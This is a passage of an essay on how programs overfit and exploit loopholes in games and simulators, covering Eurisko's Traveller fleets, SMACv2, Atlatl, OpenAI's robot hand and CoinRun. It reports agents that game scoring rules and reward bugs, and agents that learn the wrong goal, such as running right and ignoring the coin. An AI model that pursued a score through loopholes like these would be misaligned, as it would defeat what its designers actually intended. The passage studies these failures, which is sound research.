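Lenat writes that the new rules made many of Eurisko's best designs illegal or useless, but that most of its general rules of thumb still held. One was to choose a design close to the extreme, but not at it. In 1981, this had led to ships almost as slow as the rules allowed. In 1982, it quickly produced a ship with practically no defence, which had a key role in the new fleet. Most of the other ships were very fast and had no armour, and the fleet again had no large weapons. The opponent in the final resigned without firing a shot.

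The complete 1982 fleet list seems to be lost. *Note to Self* reports an unsuccessful search for it. In *Eurisko and TCS*, a discussion among Traveller players about the rules of the two tournaments, Pete also reports being unable to find it.

The best-known story about this fleet is that it sank its own damaged ships. It comes from *How David Beats Goliath*, a New Yorker article (Gladwell, 2009) quoted at length in the forum thread *Rules and Game Conventions*. According to Gladwell, the new rules made a fleet's agility one of the criteria for success in battle. Lenat told him that a damaged ship would sink itself, which raised the fleet's agility again.

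Neither of them gives the formula for fleet agility, but the trick works under two obvious ones, the average agility of the ships and the agility of the least agile ship. Suppose ten ships have an agility of 6 and damage reduces one of them to 2. The fleet's agility falls to 5.6 under the first formula and to 2 under the second, and getting rid of the damaged ship restores it to 6 under either. Pete suggests that a more agile fleet had a better chance of choosing the range at which to fight, which could be worth more than one damaged ship.

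Housman's draft contains a rule that would have allowed this. Players could abandon a ship damaged in combat, after which nobody could use, count or recover it during the battle. BE added that only ships in the fighting and reserve lines, or attacking the enemy's reserves, should count towards fleet agility. An abandoned ship would no longer lower the fleet's agility. The draft also let ships attack the enemy's reserve line if they were at least two points more agile than the enemy fleet, which would have made agility more valuable than before.

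Housman proposed abandonment to give players more tactical choices, not to stop an exploit. If the organisers adopted his rule, it gave Eurisko a new loophole, but no source shows that they did. One player in Pete's discussion points out that the published game had no rule for scuttling ships, and Pete thinks a referee may have allowed it on the day. Abandoning a ship could also have counted against a player, because Housman's instructions for scoring damage treat the ship's full original value as a loss. However, his abandonment rule excludes such ships from the victory conditions.

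The story that ships sank themselves is unconfirmed, though the draft rule makes it plausible. It depends on what Lenat remembered 27 years later. Neither his 1983 paper, which describes the second fleet, nor Johnson, who interviewed him in 1984, mentions self-destruction. Gladwell's article is also unreliable about the first fleet. In it, Lenat says the 1981 ships had no defence, but his own paper and the surviving fleet list give them heavy armour. Lenat may have confused the two years. Gladwell also says Eurisko ran on a hundred computers for ten hours a night for about a month, which is roughly 30,000 machine-hours, while the paper gives 1,300.

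### Patching the rules and drawing them at random

The second win shows that one disclosed set of rule changes failed to stop a program that searches for loopholes, but not that changing the rules is useless against such programs in general. The organisers aimed the changes at least partly at exploits they had seen, and announced them before the players submitted their fleets, so Eurisko could search the new rules for weaknesses just as it had searched the old ones.

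It had little time to do so. Lenat told Johnson that the final rules came out only about a week before the 1982 tournament, which would have been too late for Eurisko the year before. He credited the second win to the rules of thumb the program had already learned. But if he had Housman's draft in February, he could have prepared for some of the likely changes.

The second tournament also didn't measure how badly the first fleet had overfitted. Somebody would have had to enter the 1981 fleet under the 1982 rules, with as few changes as those rules allowed. It would probably have done badly. Lenat and Eurisko's method of finding good designs worked in both years, but a defence ministry would want to know whether it had revealed anything about war. Lenat thought it had revealed very little. He described its discoveries as unrealistic loopholes with perhaps no use in real naval design, which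 didn't trouble him because his aim was to win the tournament.

The organisers could have randomized the rules by writing twenty versions, collecting the fleets and only then drawing a version for each battle. In some versions missiles might run out after three turns, and in others each serious hit might wear away armour. A player who had spent four fifths of the budget on armoured missile ships would then have risked losing whenever one of those versions was drawn. Eurisko could still have searched for the fleet with the best average result over all twenty versions, but that fleet could not have relied so heavily on any one of them.

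Random draws would be less effective at discouraging tricks that add little to a fleet's cost. Two extra crew members cost next to nothing, so a player should include them even if they help in only one version out of twenty. The seven lifeboats on the 1981 list made up about half a percent of the fleet's listed cost, and would probably have been worth taking if only a few versions allowed repairs. A ban on repairs removes the lifeboats' main use in every version. A patch therefore works better for a loophole that the organisers already know about and consider unrealistic. Random draws are more useful for loopholes that nobody has found yet, provided the draws vary the rules those loopholes depend on.

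The organisers never found out whether a third set of changes would have worked. In his 1983 paper, Lenat was looking forward to that year's tournament, which would ban the detachable fuel tanks. He later told Johnson that he stayed away because the organisers had said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won again.

Some features of the game seem to have stayed the same. Both sides had equal budgets, and each match was a single battle that ended when one side lost or surrendered. In 1981, the organisers also restored the winning fleet before the next round. Lenat could lose 50 of his 96 ships in a typical battle and start the next with all 96, whereas a real admiral would have only 46 left. One contributor to *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!* objected that such fleets suited only isolated duels between opponents with identical budgets, which real navies hardly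 ever fight.

Pete defends the main idea of the 1981 fleet, though not the lifeboats, as an application of Lanchester's law. Under this law, if all the ships can fire at each other, a fleet's fighting strength grows with the square of its numbers. But with equal budgets, more ships usually means weaker ones. If five small ships each have a fifth of a large ship's firepower and a fifth of its toughness, the five together are exactly as strong as the large one. By that law, the advantage of Lenat's small ships had to come from the game's prices for armour and missiles and its rules for distributing damage. A real shipyard's prices might have favoured the twenty giants.

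## Combat simulators that began to randomize their battles

The Traveller organisers rewrote their rules by hand between tournaments, but a computer simulator can randomly generate a new battle before every run. Several simulators that researchers use to train combat programs now do this. One began doing so after researchers found that programs could win many of its battles without observing what was happening in them.

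### Winning without seeing the enemy

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a popular research benchmark from 2019, consists of small battles in StarCraft II, a computer game in which armies fight in real time. Each learning agent controls one unit, and the agents cooperate against an army run by the game's built-in program. In some of SMAC's 14 scenarios the armies are equal, in others the enemy has extra units, and a few require a specific tactic, such as using six units to block a corridor against 24. Each scenario always starts with the same units in the same places. By 2022, the leading algorithms were winning almost every battle in most scenarios.

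In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested how much these wins depended on reacting to the enemy. They trained ordinary policies, which observed the units around them, and blind ones, which received only the current time step and the identity of the unit they controlled. A blind policy can learn that unit 3 should walk east at step 5 and attack at step 12, but it cannot observe whether an enemy is there.

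In several scenarios, blind policies trained with the MAPPO algorithm did as well as ordinary policies. In a battle of 27 marines against 30, they did much worse but still won often. A second algorithm, QMIX, produced good blind policies for some battles in which MAPPO's had failed, including one between two giant walkers and 64 small attackers. Neither algorithm found a good blind policy for four scenarios: the corridor battle and three others in which the enemy had more units.

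Blind policies can succeed because the battles hardly vary. Suppose an enemy always stands eight steps east of a unit whose weapon reaches two steps. The orders "walk east for six steps, then fire" work every time. If the enemy is equally likely to be north, south, east or west, the same orders work one time in four, and the unit has to look before it moves. In general, if a battle always starts the same way and involves no chance, some fixed list of orders is as good as any policy that observes the battle. SMAC's battles were close enough to this for many such lists to win.

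The blind policies still received SMAC's list of the actions each agent can take at each step, which includes attacking an enemy only if that enemy is in range. A policy could therefore prefer attacking to moving at every step, and the unit would open fire as soon as an enemy came close. Ellis and colleagues found signs of this in a later experiment, in which they hid each enemy from every agent except the first to spot it. Hiding the enemies made little difference when the agents had the list and a large difference when they didn't. So the blind policies were not quite playing back a fixed sequence of orders, although they still couldn't see how many enemies were left or which were badly damaged.

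A second check gave a similar result. QMIX learns to estimate how much reward the team can still expect. Ellis and colleagues trained another network to reproduce these estimates from the time step, with all the details of the battle hidden. For most of an episode, its typical error was 5 to 10% of the average estimate, so the time step alone was enough to tell roughly how well the battle was going.

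The blind test is also useful for checking computer wargames. A tester could hide the map and all reports from a program, let it tune its orders over many runs, and compare its score with that of a program that sees everything. If the scores are close, doing well in that wargame is not evidence that an adviser can respond to an enemy, because the adviser may only have memorized a route.

A wargame can pass the blind test and still be easy to exploit. Suppose Red's garrison in the invented battle for the town varies between 3 and 5 points, and Blue can see its size. A blind plan will often send the wrong number of troops, but an adviser that looks first can send exactly three times the garrison in every run and exploit the 3:1 threshold just as reliably as before.

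### Random teams and random starting positions

SMACv2, the successor that Ellis and colleagues built, randomizes each team's units and starting positions. It also gives each type of unit roughly its true sight and attack ranges from StarCraft, instead of the same ranges for all types.

Each battle uses three types of unit from one of the game's three races. Each place in the team is filled by one of two common types, with a 45% chance each, or by a special type, with a 10% chance. In half of the starting layouts, the agents' units appear at random on one side of the map and the enemy's positions mirror them.

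In the other half, they start in the centre, with enemies along the four diagonals. When the teams are the same size, they also have the same types of unit.

In SMACv2, the blind policies did not learn to play well in any scenario, even those in which ordinary policies often won. They still had the list of available actions, so the comparison with SMAC is fair. The estimates of future reward were also harder to reproduce from the time step alone. Hiding the battle increased the error by at most 7% of the average estimate in any SMAC scenario, but by 12 to 18% in SMACv2's five-unit battles.

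The leading algorithms also struggled on SMACv2. After 10 million training steps, they won roughly half their battles against teams of equal size and very few when the enemy had extra units, especially at 20 against 23. Ellis and colleagues trained new policies on SMACv2 instead of testing the old ones there, so the fall from near-perfect scores shows that the random battles are harder to learn, but it doesn't measure how badly the old policies had overfitted.

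The three changes affected the difficulty by different amounts. When Ellis and colleagues removed the random starting positions from the five-unit battles, MAPPO's win rate rose to nearly 100%. Some narrower mixes of units also made the battles much easier, while going back to uniform ranges had only a small effect. Randomizing only the teams would have produced many different battles that a standard algorithm could still win almost every time.

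SMACv2 also has regularities that agents can exploit. The built-in enemy tends to chase the agents' units aggressively, so they can lure it out of position wherever they start. In the mirrored layout, a unit can infer an enemy's position from its own before seeing it. One race has a unit called the baneling, which rolls into its enemies and explodes. In battles with many banelings, the agents learned to spread out and hide in the corners, a strategy that could win if the enemy's banelings blew themselves up.

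Making banelings rare reduces the value of this trick but doesn't eliminate it. If each unit has a 10% chance of being a baneling, fewer than 1% of five-unit teams have three or more. Rarity can also hide an adviser's weaknesses, because rare variants barely affect its average score. A policy that lost every battle with three or more banelings would lower its average win rate by less than one percentage point.

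### Hexagon maps drawn at random

*Playing Hex and Counter Wargames using Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Palma, Santos and Dias, 2025) used random maps in a game closer to a traditional board wargame. Two players move infantry and armour over a board of 5 by 5 hexagons, and whoever controls more of the victory hexagons after the last turn wins. The terrain of each hexagon (plains, mountain, forest or swamp) affects movement and multiplies the strength of the troops who attack from it or defend it. The side with the lower total strength in a fight loses its strongest unit, and if the totals are equal, both sides lose one.

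The program learned by playing against itself, using a method based on AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess, shogi and Go. Palma and colleagues tested it in two forms. The network alone picked the move it rated highest, while the search agent used the same network to try out sequences of moves before choosing. One opponent moved at random, and the other was Goal Rush, a simple script that sends every unit towards the nearest victory hexagon and attacks anything in the way. The table shows how often the program beat Goal Rush over 250 games, as first player and then as second player.

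| Map | Units per side | Search agent | Network alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed, symmetric map | 2 | 76.8% / 80.5% | 73.0% / 75.6% |
| The same map with reinforcements | 4 | 94.4% / 98.0% | 79.2% / 89.2% |
| A new random map each game | 3 | 92.8% / 80.4% | 60.4% / 59.2% |

On random maps, the network alone won only about 60% of its games against this crude opponent and lost about 11%, whereas it had lost none on the fixed map with two units. Palma and colleagues argue that random maps force the network to understand strategy instead of memorizing the best move in each position. The network certainly couldn't memorize every map, because four terrain types on 25 hexagons allow about a quadrillion of them. But these results don't show that training on random maps produced better strategy. The forces differed between the scenarios, and nobody tested the fixed-map network on random maps,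 which would have measured its held-out gap.

Search helped much more on the random maps, adding 32 percentage points for the first player and 21 for the second, compared with 4 and 5 on the fixed map with two units. Some of this gain may come from having more units to coordinate, since search also added 15 and 9 points on the fixed map with reinforcements. Still, planning programs also did well on unfamiliar maps in the competitions that Goodman and colleagues reviewed. But trying out moves also helps a program exploit the rules. In this game, the side with slightly more strength always wins the fight, so a search agent can find the smallest force needed to win on any map.

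Random terrain also left the order of play unchanged. The search agent did better as first player, which Palma and colleagues attribute to being able to choose the fights and receive reinforcements before the enemy. Random maps don't remove this advantage, just as random turn lengths didn't remove Blue's advantage from firing first.

Board size was another limit. In a simpler game with one unit and only plains, Palma and colleagues trained networks on many 5 by 5 boards and tested them on boards of up to 12 by 12. Performance fell sharply as the boards grew. The researchers suggest that longer training might have helped, or that lessons from small boards may not carry over directly to large ones.

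### Atlatl: when random battles are too hard to learn from

Atlatl is a deliberately simple hexagon wargame from the US Naval Postgraduate School. Blue gains a point for each point of damage it inflicts and loses one for each it suffers, and whichever side controls the cities earns points every phase. A setting determines how many different scenarios the program generates before repeating them. Earlier agents that observed the whole board did well on boards of up to 5 by 5 with about five scenarios or fewer, but usually did poorly with more.

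*Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming* (Black and Darken, 2024) reports the same contrast on a 10 by 10 board. An agent that observed the whole board and trained on a single scenario averaged 1,096 points in that scenario, compared with 814 for a hand-written script. When every game started from a new random position, the same type of agent learned very slowly, even with more than twice as many training steps. Judging by the first result alone, the agent would have seemed better at this wargame than the script.

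Black and Darken also tried giving the agent a different view of the board, centred on the unit about to move. It shows the nearest hexagons in full detail and gives only a rough summary of everything farther away. *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, Black's doctoral dissertation (2024), compares the two views on random boards of different sizes. The opponent was always Pass-Agg, a script that attacks when its side is at least as strong as the enemy and otherwise falls back towards a city. The table gives Blue's average score over 100,000 games.

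| Board | Centred view | Whole-board view | Pass-Agg | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 181 | 32 | 50 | −340 |
| 5 × 5 | 225 | −489 | 124 | −629 |
| 7 × 7 | −154 | −809 | 133 | −865 |
| 10 × 10 | −620 | −1,116 | 135 | −1,158 |

On the 5 by 5 boards, both agents trained for 10 million steps on the same kind of random battles, but one clearly beat the script's score and the other did little better than random moves. Black suggests that the centred view makes it easier to generalize. With that view, an enemy directly to the east looks much the same to the agent from one corner of the board as from another, so the agent can recognize what different battles have in common and use what it has already learned.

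On larger boards, even the agent with the centred view fell well behind the script. It could not memorize one good sequence of moves because the battles were random, and 10 million steps were not enough for it to learn a good general strategy. If an adviser scores poorly after a tester randomizes a wargame, the tester therefore can't conclude that the adviser relied on tricks, because it may have had too little training.

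Another of Black's experiments also used random 5 by 5 boards, with two to four units on each side, one city and ten phases. Four learned agents, all with the whole-board view, and four scripts each played against Pass-Agg again. The best learned agent averaged 22 points. Every script did better, including one that always attacks, which averaged 43. Pass-Agg averaged 69 as Blue against itself. The generator seems to treat both sides alike, so Blue probably benefits from the order of moves. An agent playing Blue would therefore need to average about 69 points to match Pass-Agg.

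Black then combined all eight programs. A separate network for each program predicted the final score if that program played the rest of the game, and at every move the combined agent followed the program with the highest prediction. It averaged about 130 points, compared with 80 for the best single script and 94 for a combination of the four scripts. The learned agents were evidently useful in some positions, despite their poor averages. The test used new boards, but the opponent was still Pass-Agg, the one the networks had learned to predict scores against.

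### One battle or hundreds

A tester who doesn't trust a random generator to produce sensible battles can use a large library of scenarios instead. *WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach to test language models. Its questions come from more than 400,000 recorded games on the MiaoSuan wargaming platform, where people and AI programs have fought each other in 225 scenarios. The armies range from three units a side to more than a hundred.

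One part of the benchmark has 424 multiple-choice questions about the situation on the battlefield. Overall, human participants scored 79.9, the best of four AI models, Doubao-v1, scored 58.2, and another model, GLM-4V, scored 27.0. The order of these two models reversed on questions that asked for an analysis of the whole situation, where GLM-4V came first among the models with 37.5 and Doubao-v1 scored 29.2.

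That reversal may be mostly noise. All four models' scores on the situation questions are consistent with a set of 24 questions, in which case GLM-4V answered nine correctly and Doubao-v1 seven. A single scenario can mislead because it tests a narrow set of skills and often provides too few results to measure even those. Someone who ran the blind test only on SMAC's corridor battle would have concluded that SMAC requires close attention to the enemy, while some of its other scenarios would have suggested that it requires none.

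The library offers more kinds of battle than SMACv2 or Atlatl, but it has a finite number of scenarios, so an adviser that had studied the recorded games could learn what usually works in each. Yin and colleagues can add questions from new games, but a fair test of unfamiliar battles would also have to withhold some scenarios entirely.

### What the random battles had in common

The three simulators varied different things, and each left a good deal unchanged.

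| Simulator | Drawn at random | The same in every battle |
|---|---|---|
| SMACv2 | Types of unit, starting positions | Built-in enemy program, abilities of each type of unit, two patterns of layout |
| Palma and colleagues' random maps | Terrain, victory hexagons | Four terrain types, combat rule, forces, order of play |
| Black's random Atlatl boards | Number and positions of units, position of the city | Pass-Agg as the enemy, infantry only, combat and scoring rules |

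The scoring rules determine what the agents learn to pursue in a battle. In Atlatl, a side that enters a city keeps control of it after leaving, until an enemy unit moves in, so a unit can run through an undefended city and keep earning points from it while fighting elsewhere. Atlatl also removes any unit whose strength falls below 50 and awards its remaining strength to the other side as points. If a unit has a strength of 51, a hit that reduces its strength by two earns the attacker 51 points, two for the damage and 49 for the removal. An adviser can use both rules on any board, wherever the units are.

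SMAC's reward also had a fault of this kind, a bug that let agents earn reward when enemy units healed. Ellis and colleagues fixed it in SMACv2, because varying the teams or starting positions would not have removed it. A designer who knows about a loophole should close it, as with the lifeboats in Traveller.

Testers can vary the enemy without first finding a loophole. The SMACv2 tests and Black's comparisons each used a single enemy program, and Palma and colleagues used only Goal Rush and an opponent that moved at random. With so few opponents, a tester can't tell good tactics from tactics that happen to beat those opponents. Atlatl already has several scripts that fight differently, so a tester could let an adviser train against two of them and hold back the others for testing, as with held-out maps.

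## Robot training and platform games: domain randomization and procedural generation compared

The people who built the combat simulators could test their programs only on more simulated battles. Researchers who train robots in a simulator can also run the result on a real robot, which shows whether varying the simulator helped outside it. They mainly use domain randomization, redrawing the simulator's parameters at random for every episode so the robot can't learn to depend on one set of values. Researchers who train programs to play video games often use procedural generation, in which an algorithm with random inputs builds new levels, much as SMACv2 builds new battles.

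### The objective, and Jakobi's rule for what to vary

Let *λ* stand for everything the tester can set in a simulator, such as friction, weights or a combat threshold. Let *J*(*π*, *λ*) be the average total reward that a policy *π* earns in a simulator with those settings. Ordinary training maximizes *J* for a single value of *λ*. Domain randomization chooses the policy that maximizes

E[*J*(*π*, *λ*)], with *λ* ~ *P*,

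where *P* is the variant distribution and E takes the average over it. In the invented battle for the town, *λ* is the hidden combat threshold and *J* is Blue's chance of success, and the plan of sending twelve points scores 2/3.

A real robot has one fixed set of properties, which nobody knows exactly. Researchers hope that a policy that does well on average over *P* will also do well on the real robot, but such a policy can still fail in a few variants, and the robot may resemble one of those.

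In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (1997), Nick Jakobi, who evolved control programs for small robots at the University of Sussex, proposed a rule for choosing which features of a simulator to vary. Under his rule, features that come only from the simulator's implementation vary so much from trial to trial that no control program can succeed by relying on them. Features with a basis in reality also vary, but only enough for the program to tolerate the simulator's errors.

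In a combat table, the general advantage of a larger force has a basis in reality. The sudden jump at 3:1, the direction of rounding and the flat odds within each column are implementation features. A tester following Jakobi would randomize all three over wide ranges, but vary the larger force's advantage only as far as the historical evidence allows. Moving only the jump, as in the invented battle, would not satisfy Jakobi's rule, because the odds below it would stay flat.

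It is hard to decide which features are real, as the conflicting evidence on the 3:1 rule shows. If the tester randomizes a real effect too widely, the adviser learns to ignore it. If the tester mistakes an artefact for a real effect, the adviser can keep exploiting the artefact. A roboticist, unlike the tester, can check a doubtful case on the robot.

### OpenAI's robot hand

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes how OpenAI trained a policy in simulation to turn a block in the palm of a five-fingered robot hand. The policy had to bring the block to one target orientation after another. A trial ended when it dropped the block, took more than 80 seconds over one target or reached 50 targets in a row. The simulator only roughly matched the real hand. For example, it applied forces directly to the joints, whereas the real hand moves its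 joints by pulling on tendons.

For each episode, the researchers multiplied the masses of the block and the hand's parts by random factors between 0.5 and 1.5, friction by 0.7 to 1.3, and the damping of the joints by 0.3 to 3. They also varied the block's size by up to 5% and changed gravity slightly. To imitate effects the simulator left out, they added delays, slack in the motors and small random pushes. A separate network estimated the block's position from camera images, and the researchers varied the lighting, colours and camera angles in those images.

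They also did not give the policy readings from the pressure sensors in the real hand's fingertips, because those readings depend on air pressure and temperature, among other things, and would have been hard to simulate.

On the real hand, the policy trained with all the randomizations achieved a median of 13 rotations in a row over ten trials, while a policy trained with none achieved a median of 0. Removing either the physical randomizations or the imitated effects reduced the median to 2. Removing only the observation noise reduced it to 8.5, but single trials with the full set ranged from 1 to 50 rotations, so ten trials can't establish that this difference is real. The drop from 13 to 0 is much more convincing, because the best of the ten trials without randomization reached only 6.

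In simulation, the same fully randomized policy had a median of 50. Some failures on the real hand came from things that no variant contained. For example, the edge of an object sometimes caught in a screw hole, and the simulated hand had none. With a ball, the researchers never got more than a few rotations in a row. They suggest that they had not varied anything related to rolling, or that a rolling object is more sensitive to small imperfections in the hand.

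Choosing the ranges had taken a lot of manual tuning, with repeated tests on the robot. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) automated this step. The method starts with a single simulator whose settings are based on measurements of the real hand. At intervals, it sets one randomly chosen parameter to the edge of its current range and records how well the policy performs. It widens the range if the average result is good enough and narrows it if the result is poor, so the ranges grow as the policy improves.

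The table shows the average number of successes out of 50 on the block task. The simulated trials used the hand-set ranges.

| Training | In simulation | On the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first two policies differed only in the simulators they trained on. In simulation, the policy with hand-set ranges did slightly better, partly because the test used the variants it had trained on. On the real hand, the other policy did about five times as well. The longest-trained policy's ranges were on average about 30% wider than the second policy's, but it also had much more training, so its result doesn't show how much the extra width contributed.

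The manually set ranges had worked a year earlier. When Akkaya and colleagues retested the 2018 policy on the robot hand, its average fell from 18.8 to 4.0, presumably because they had since modified the hand. Part of the original success had come from fitting the ranges to one machine.

The contrast was even larger for networks that worked from camera images. A network trained without randomized images misjudged the orientation of a simulated Rubik's cube by 4 degrees on average, and that of a real one by 129 degrees. With randomized images, the average error was 6.5 degrees on the simulated cube and 7.8 degrees on the real one. A test in simulation alone would therefore have favored the network that failed on the real cube.

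The best policy could also turn the faces of a Rubik's cube one-handed, following moves calculated by ordinary software. Using a cube with built-in sensors, it completed a full sequence of 26 face turns in two out of ten trials and at least half the sequence in six. Using cameras alone, it reached the halfway point twice and never completed the sequence. Training took the equivalent of about 13,000 years of experience.

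Researchers still widen randomization ranges automatically during training. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) compares several ways of training a simulated robot hand to turn a cube, and widens the ranges whenever a policy reaches a success threshold. Better policies therefore end up with harder simulators, which makes their scores hard to compare, so the paper tests the final policies at one fixed level of randomization. A wargame tester who made the variants harder as an adviser improved would need to compare advisers on a common set of variants for the same reason.

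### How a policy with memory identifies the variant

The robot hand's policy did not receive the block's weight or slipperiness as input, so this variation was hidden. But the settings stayed the same throughout an episode, and the policy had a memory that carried information from one decision to the next, so it could learn about the block by handling it.

Several experiments suggest that it did. In 2018, the policy with memory achieved a median of 13 rotations on the real hand, while two versions without memory achieved medians of 3 and 3.5. Andrychowicz and colleagues tested the versions at different times, so changes in the hand may explain some of the difference. In a simulator without randomization, however, policies with and without memory learned equally well, which suggests that memory helped because the simulators varied.

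In 2019, the researchers trained a second, small network to predict from the policy's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its predictions were no better than chance at the start of an episode, but within seconds they were right more than 80% of the time. For the cube's mass, accuracy was only 50 to 60% in the Rubik's cube task, perhaps because mass made less difference to how the hand had to move. The parameters they examined also included gravity, which varied between 6 and 14 m/s², and the simulator's time step, which varied between 0.05 and 0.13 seconds.

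The memory could contain this information without the policy using it, so Akkaya and colleagues interfered with simulated episodes. The policy normally needed about 5.6 seconds for its first flip of the cube and about 4 seconds for later ones. When they erased its memory after the tenth flip, it slowed down and then recovered. Erasing the memory could have slowed the policy by interrupting a movement in progress, but it slowed down in the same way when they kept the memory and drew new random physics settings. In that case it also failed more often, probably because it was still acting on what it had learned about the old settings.

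A wargame adviser could do the same with a hidden combat table. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be 2.5 or 3.5, and Blue keeps attacking at 3:1. Each attack then succeeds with probability 5/6 or 1/2, respectively. After ten attacks, the best rule is to guess the lower threshold if Blue has won at least seven and the higher one otherwise, which is right about 88% of the time. The adviser can then exploit the table almost as if somebody had disclosed it.

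Learning the odds from early fighting is also useful in a real war. But a strategic game may contain only two or three large battles, whereas the robot hand made about 60 decisions in its first five seconds. The adviser may also be learning only to recognize which of the tester's variants it is in, and that would not help in a war unlike any of them.

### Too few variants, and ranges that are too wide

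A tester can't average over every possible simulator, so in practice the adviser tunes its policy on a sample of them. The best score on that sample overestimates the policy's average score across all simulators. Fabio Muratore and colleagues call this error simulation optimization bias and analyse it for robots in *Domain Randomization for Simulation-Based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment* (2018).

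Suppose an attack from the north wins on half of all maps, an attack from the south wins on the other half, and the adviser has to choose one before seeing the map. Each plan therefore has a true success rate of 50%. An adviser who tunes on a single map picks whichever attack wins there and reports a success rate of 100%. With two maps, the better plan's success rate on those maps averages 75%. With ten maps it averages 62%, and with a hundred, 54%. These rates exceed 50% because the adviser chose the plan that happened to suit the sample.

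The general argument is short. Let *Ĵ*(*π*) be a policy's average score on the sampled variants. For any policy chosen in advance, the expected value of *Ĵ*(*π*) is its true average. The highest score on the sample is at least as high as that policy's score, so

E[max *Ĵ*(*π*)] ≥ max E[*Ĵ*(*π*)].

The left side is the score the adviser can expect to report, the right side is the best possible policy's true average score, and the difference between them is the bias. The expected held-out gap is at least as large as the bias, because the tuned policy may also be worse than the best one. Muratore and colleagues compared a candidate policy with others trained on different samples, and kept enlarging the samples until their estimate of the candidate's possible shortfall was small enough.

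How often the tester redraws the settings matters for the same reason. *Scaffolding Dexterous Manipulation with Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a policy trained for direct use on a real robot. The researchers drew the joints' stiffness and damping once for each parallel simulator and kept them fixed during training, so the policy trained on at most as many joint variants as there were simulators. The bias would probably be small with thousands of simulators, but not with ten.

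The shape of the distribution matters as well as its range. OpenAI in 2018 and *Scaffolding Dexterous Manipulation with Vision-Language Models* both multiplied joint damping by a random factor between 0.3 and 3. OpenAI sampled the factor uniformly on a logarithmic scale, so about half of the damping values were below the starting value. The later work sampled it uniformly on an ordinary scale, so only about a quarter were, and its policy trained mostly with damping above the starting value.

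Wide ranges make training take longer. OpenAI's policy needed about 3 years of simulated experience to learn to turn the block without randomization, and about 100 years to do equally well with full randomization. Akkaya and colleagues also found that training took longer when they fixed wider ranges from the start, and that widening the ranges gradually was faster.

Wide ranges can also make a policy too cautious. If the combat threshold lies between 2.5 and 3.5, Blue needs fourteen points to be sure of the better odds against Red's four. If the range runs from 2 to 4, Blue needs sixteen. If the true threshold is 3, twelve points would have been enough, so Blue commits four extra points under the wider range instead of two. A policy that can identify the variant early avoids some of this excess, but an adviser who has to commit all the troops at the start can't.

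Automatic widening doesn't solve this. It stops when the policy no longer performs well enough, so the limits depend on the policy's ability and not on what is realistic. Training a robot hand under gravity of 14 m/s², which it would never encounter on Earth, did no obvious harm. But in a wargame, the same procedure might fill the training set with absurd wars that the adviser happens to handle well.

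### How many levels CoinRun needed

Procedural generation makes it easy to measure how many variants a program needs, because the generator can supply as many as the researchers want. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced a simple game called CoinRun for this purpose. The player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin at the right end. The coin is the only source of reward.

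They trained some agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on an unlimited supply, for 256 million steps each. Then they tested every agent on new levels from the same generator. The table gives the share of levels that agents with a smaller and a larger neural network solved.

| Training levels | Smaller network: training / new levels | Larger network: training / new levels |
|---|---|---|
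| 100 | 99.5% / 66.8% | 99.4% / 66.6% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% / 72.5% | 97.7% / 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% / 78.4% | 97.7% / 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% / 87.6% | 98.0% / 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% / 90.0% | 98.1% / 98.3% |

With 100 levels, both networks had a held-out gap of about 33 percentage points. With 4,000 levels, the gap was about 2 points for the larger network and 12 for the smaller one. The number of variants an adviser needs therefore depends on the adviser, and it also depends on the game. In a maze game, agents with the larger network and an added memory still had a gap of 12 points after training on 16,000 mazes, and the gap disappeared only at about 128,000. In 2019, Cobbe and other colleagues released Procgen, a set of sixteen procedurally generated games, and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap.

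In one experiment with 500 training levels, the researchers sometimes replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one. This also improved results on new levels, and by more than several standard remedies for overfitting did, probably because the agent had to recover from situations it would not have chosen. Dice may help a wargame adviser in the same way by disrupting any plan that depends on an exact sequence of events, but they don't change the combat table.

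All these tests used new levels from the same generator that had made the training levels. Cobbe and colleagues cite earlier work by Justesen and colleagues, who also tested agents on levels designed by people. The agents' performance on those levels depended strongly on which generator had made their training levels.

### The coin that was always at the end

An agent that solves 98% of new CoinRun levels may not be looking for the coin, because the coin is always at the right end of the level and an agent that just runs right gets the same reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

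The researchers call this failure "goal misgeneralization" because the agent keeps its abilities but uses them for the wrong goal. When they let agents pass through the wall at the end of the level, the agents that reached it kept going right in all 114 cases, because they had learned to go right rather than to find the wall or the coin.

A replication, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 levels. When the coin was moved, the agent picked it up in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. *CoinRun* suggests that the agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Even after 100,000 levels, it had not learned to look for the coin, because the coin was in the same place in every training level.

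Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of the levels. Randomizing just 2% of the levels made the agents far more likely to go for the coin in the test, and larger shares helped more. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

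Surprisingly, 2% was enough, even though an agent that only runs right loses very little reward. If it picks up 59% of the moved coins by accident, it misses the other 41%, and because coins are moved in only 2% of levels, it loses less than 1% of its total reward. But an agent that looks for the coin loses no reward in the other 98% of levels, where both strategies lead to the same place, so even a slight advantage can be enough for the agent to learn to look for the coin.

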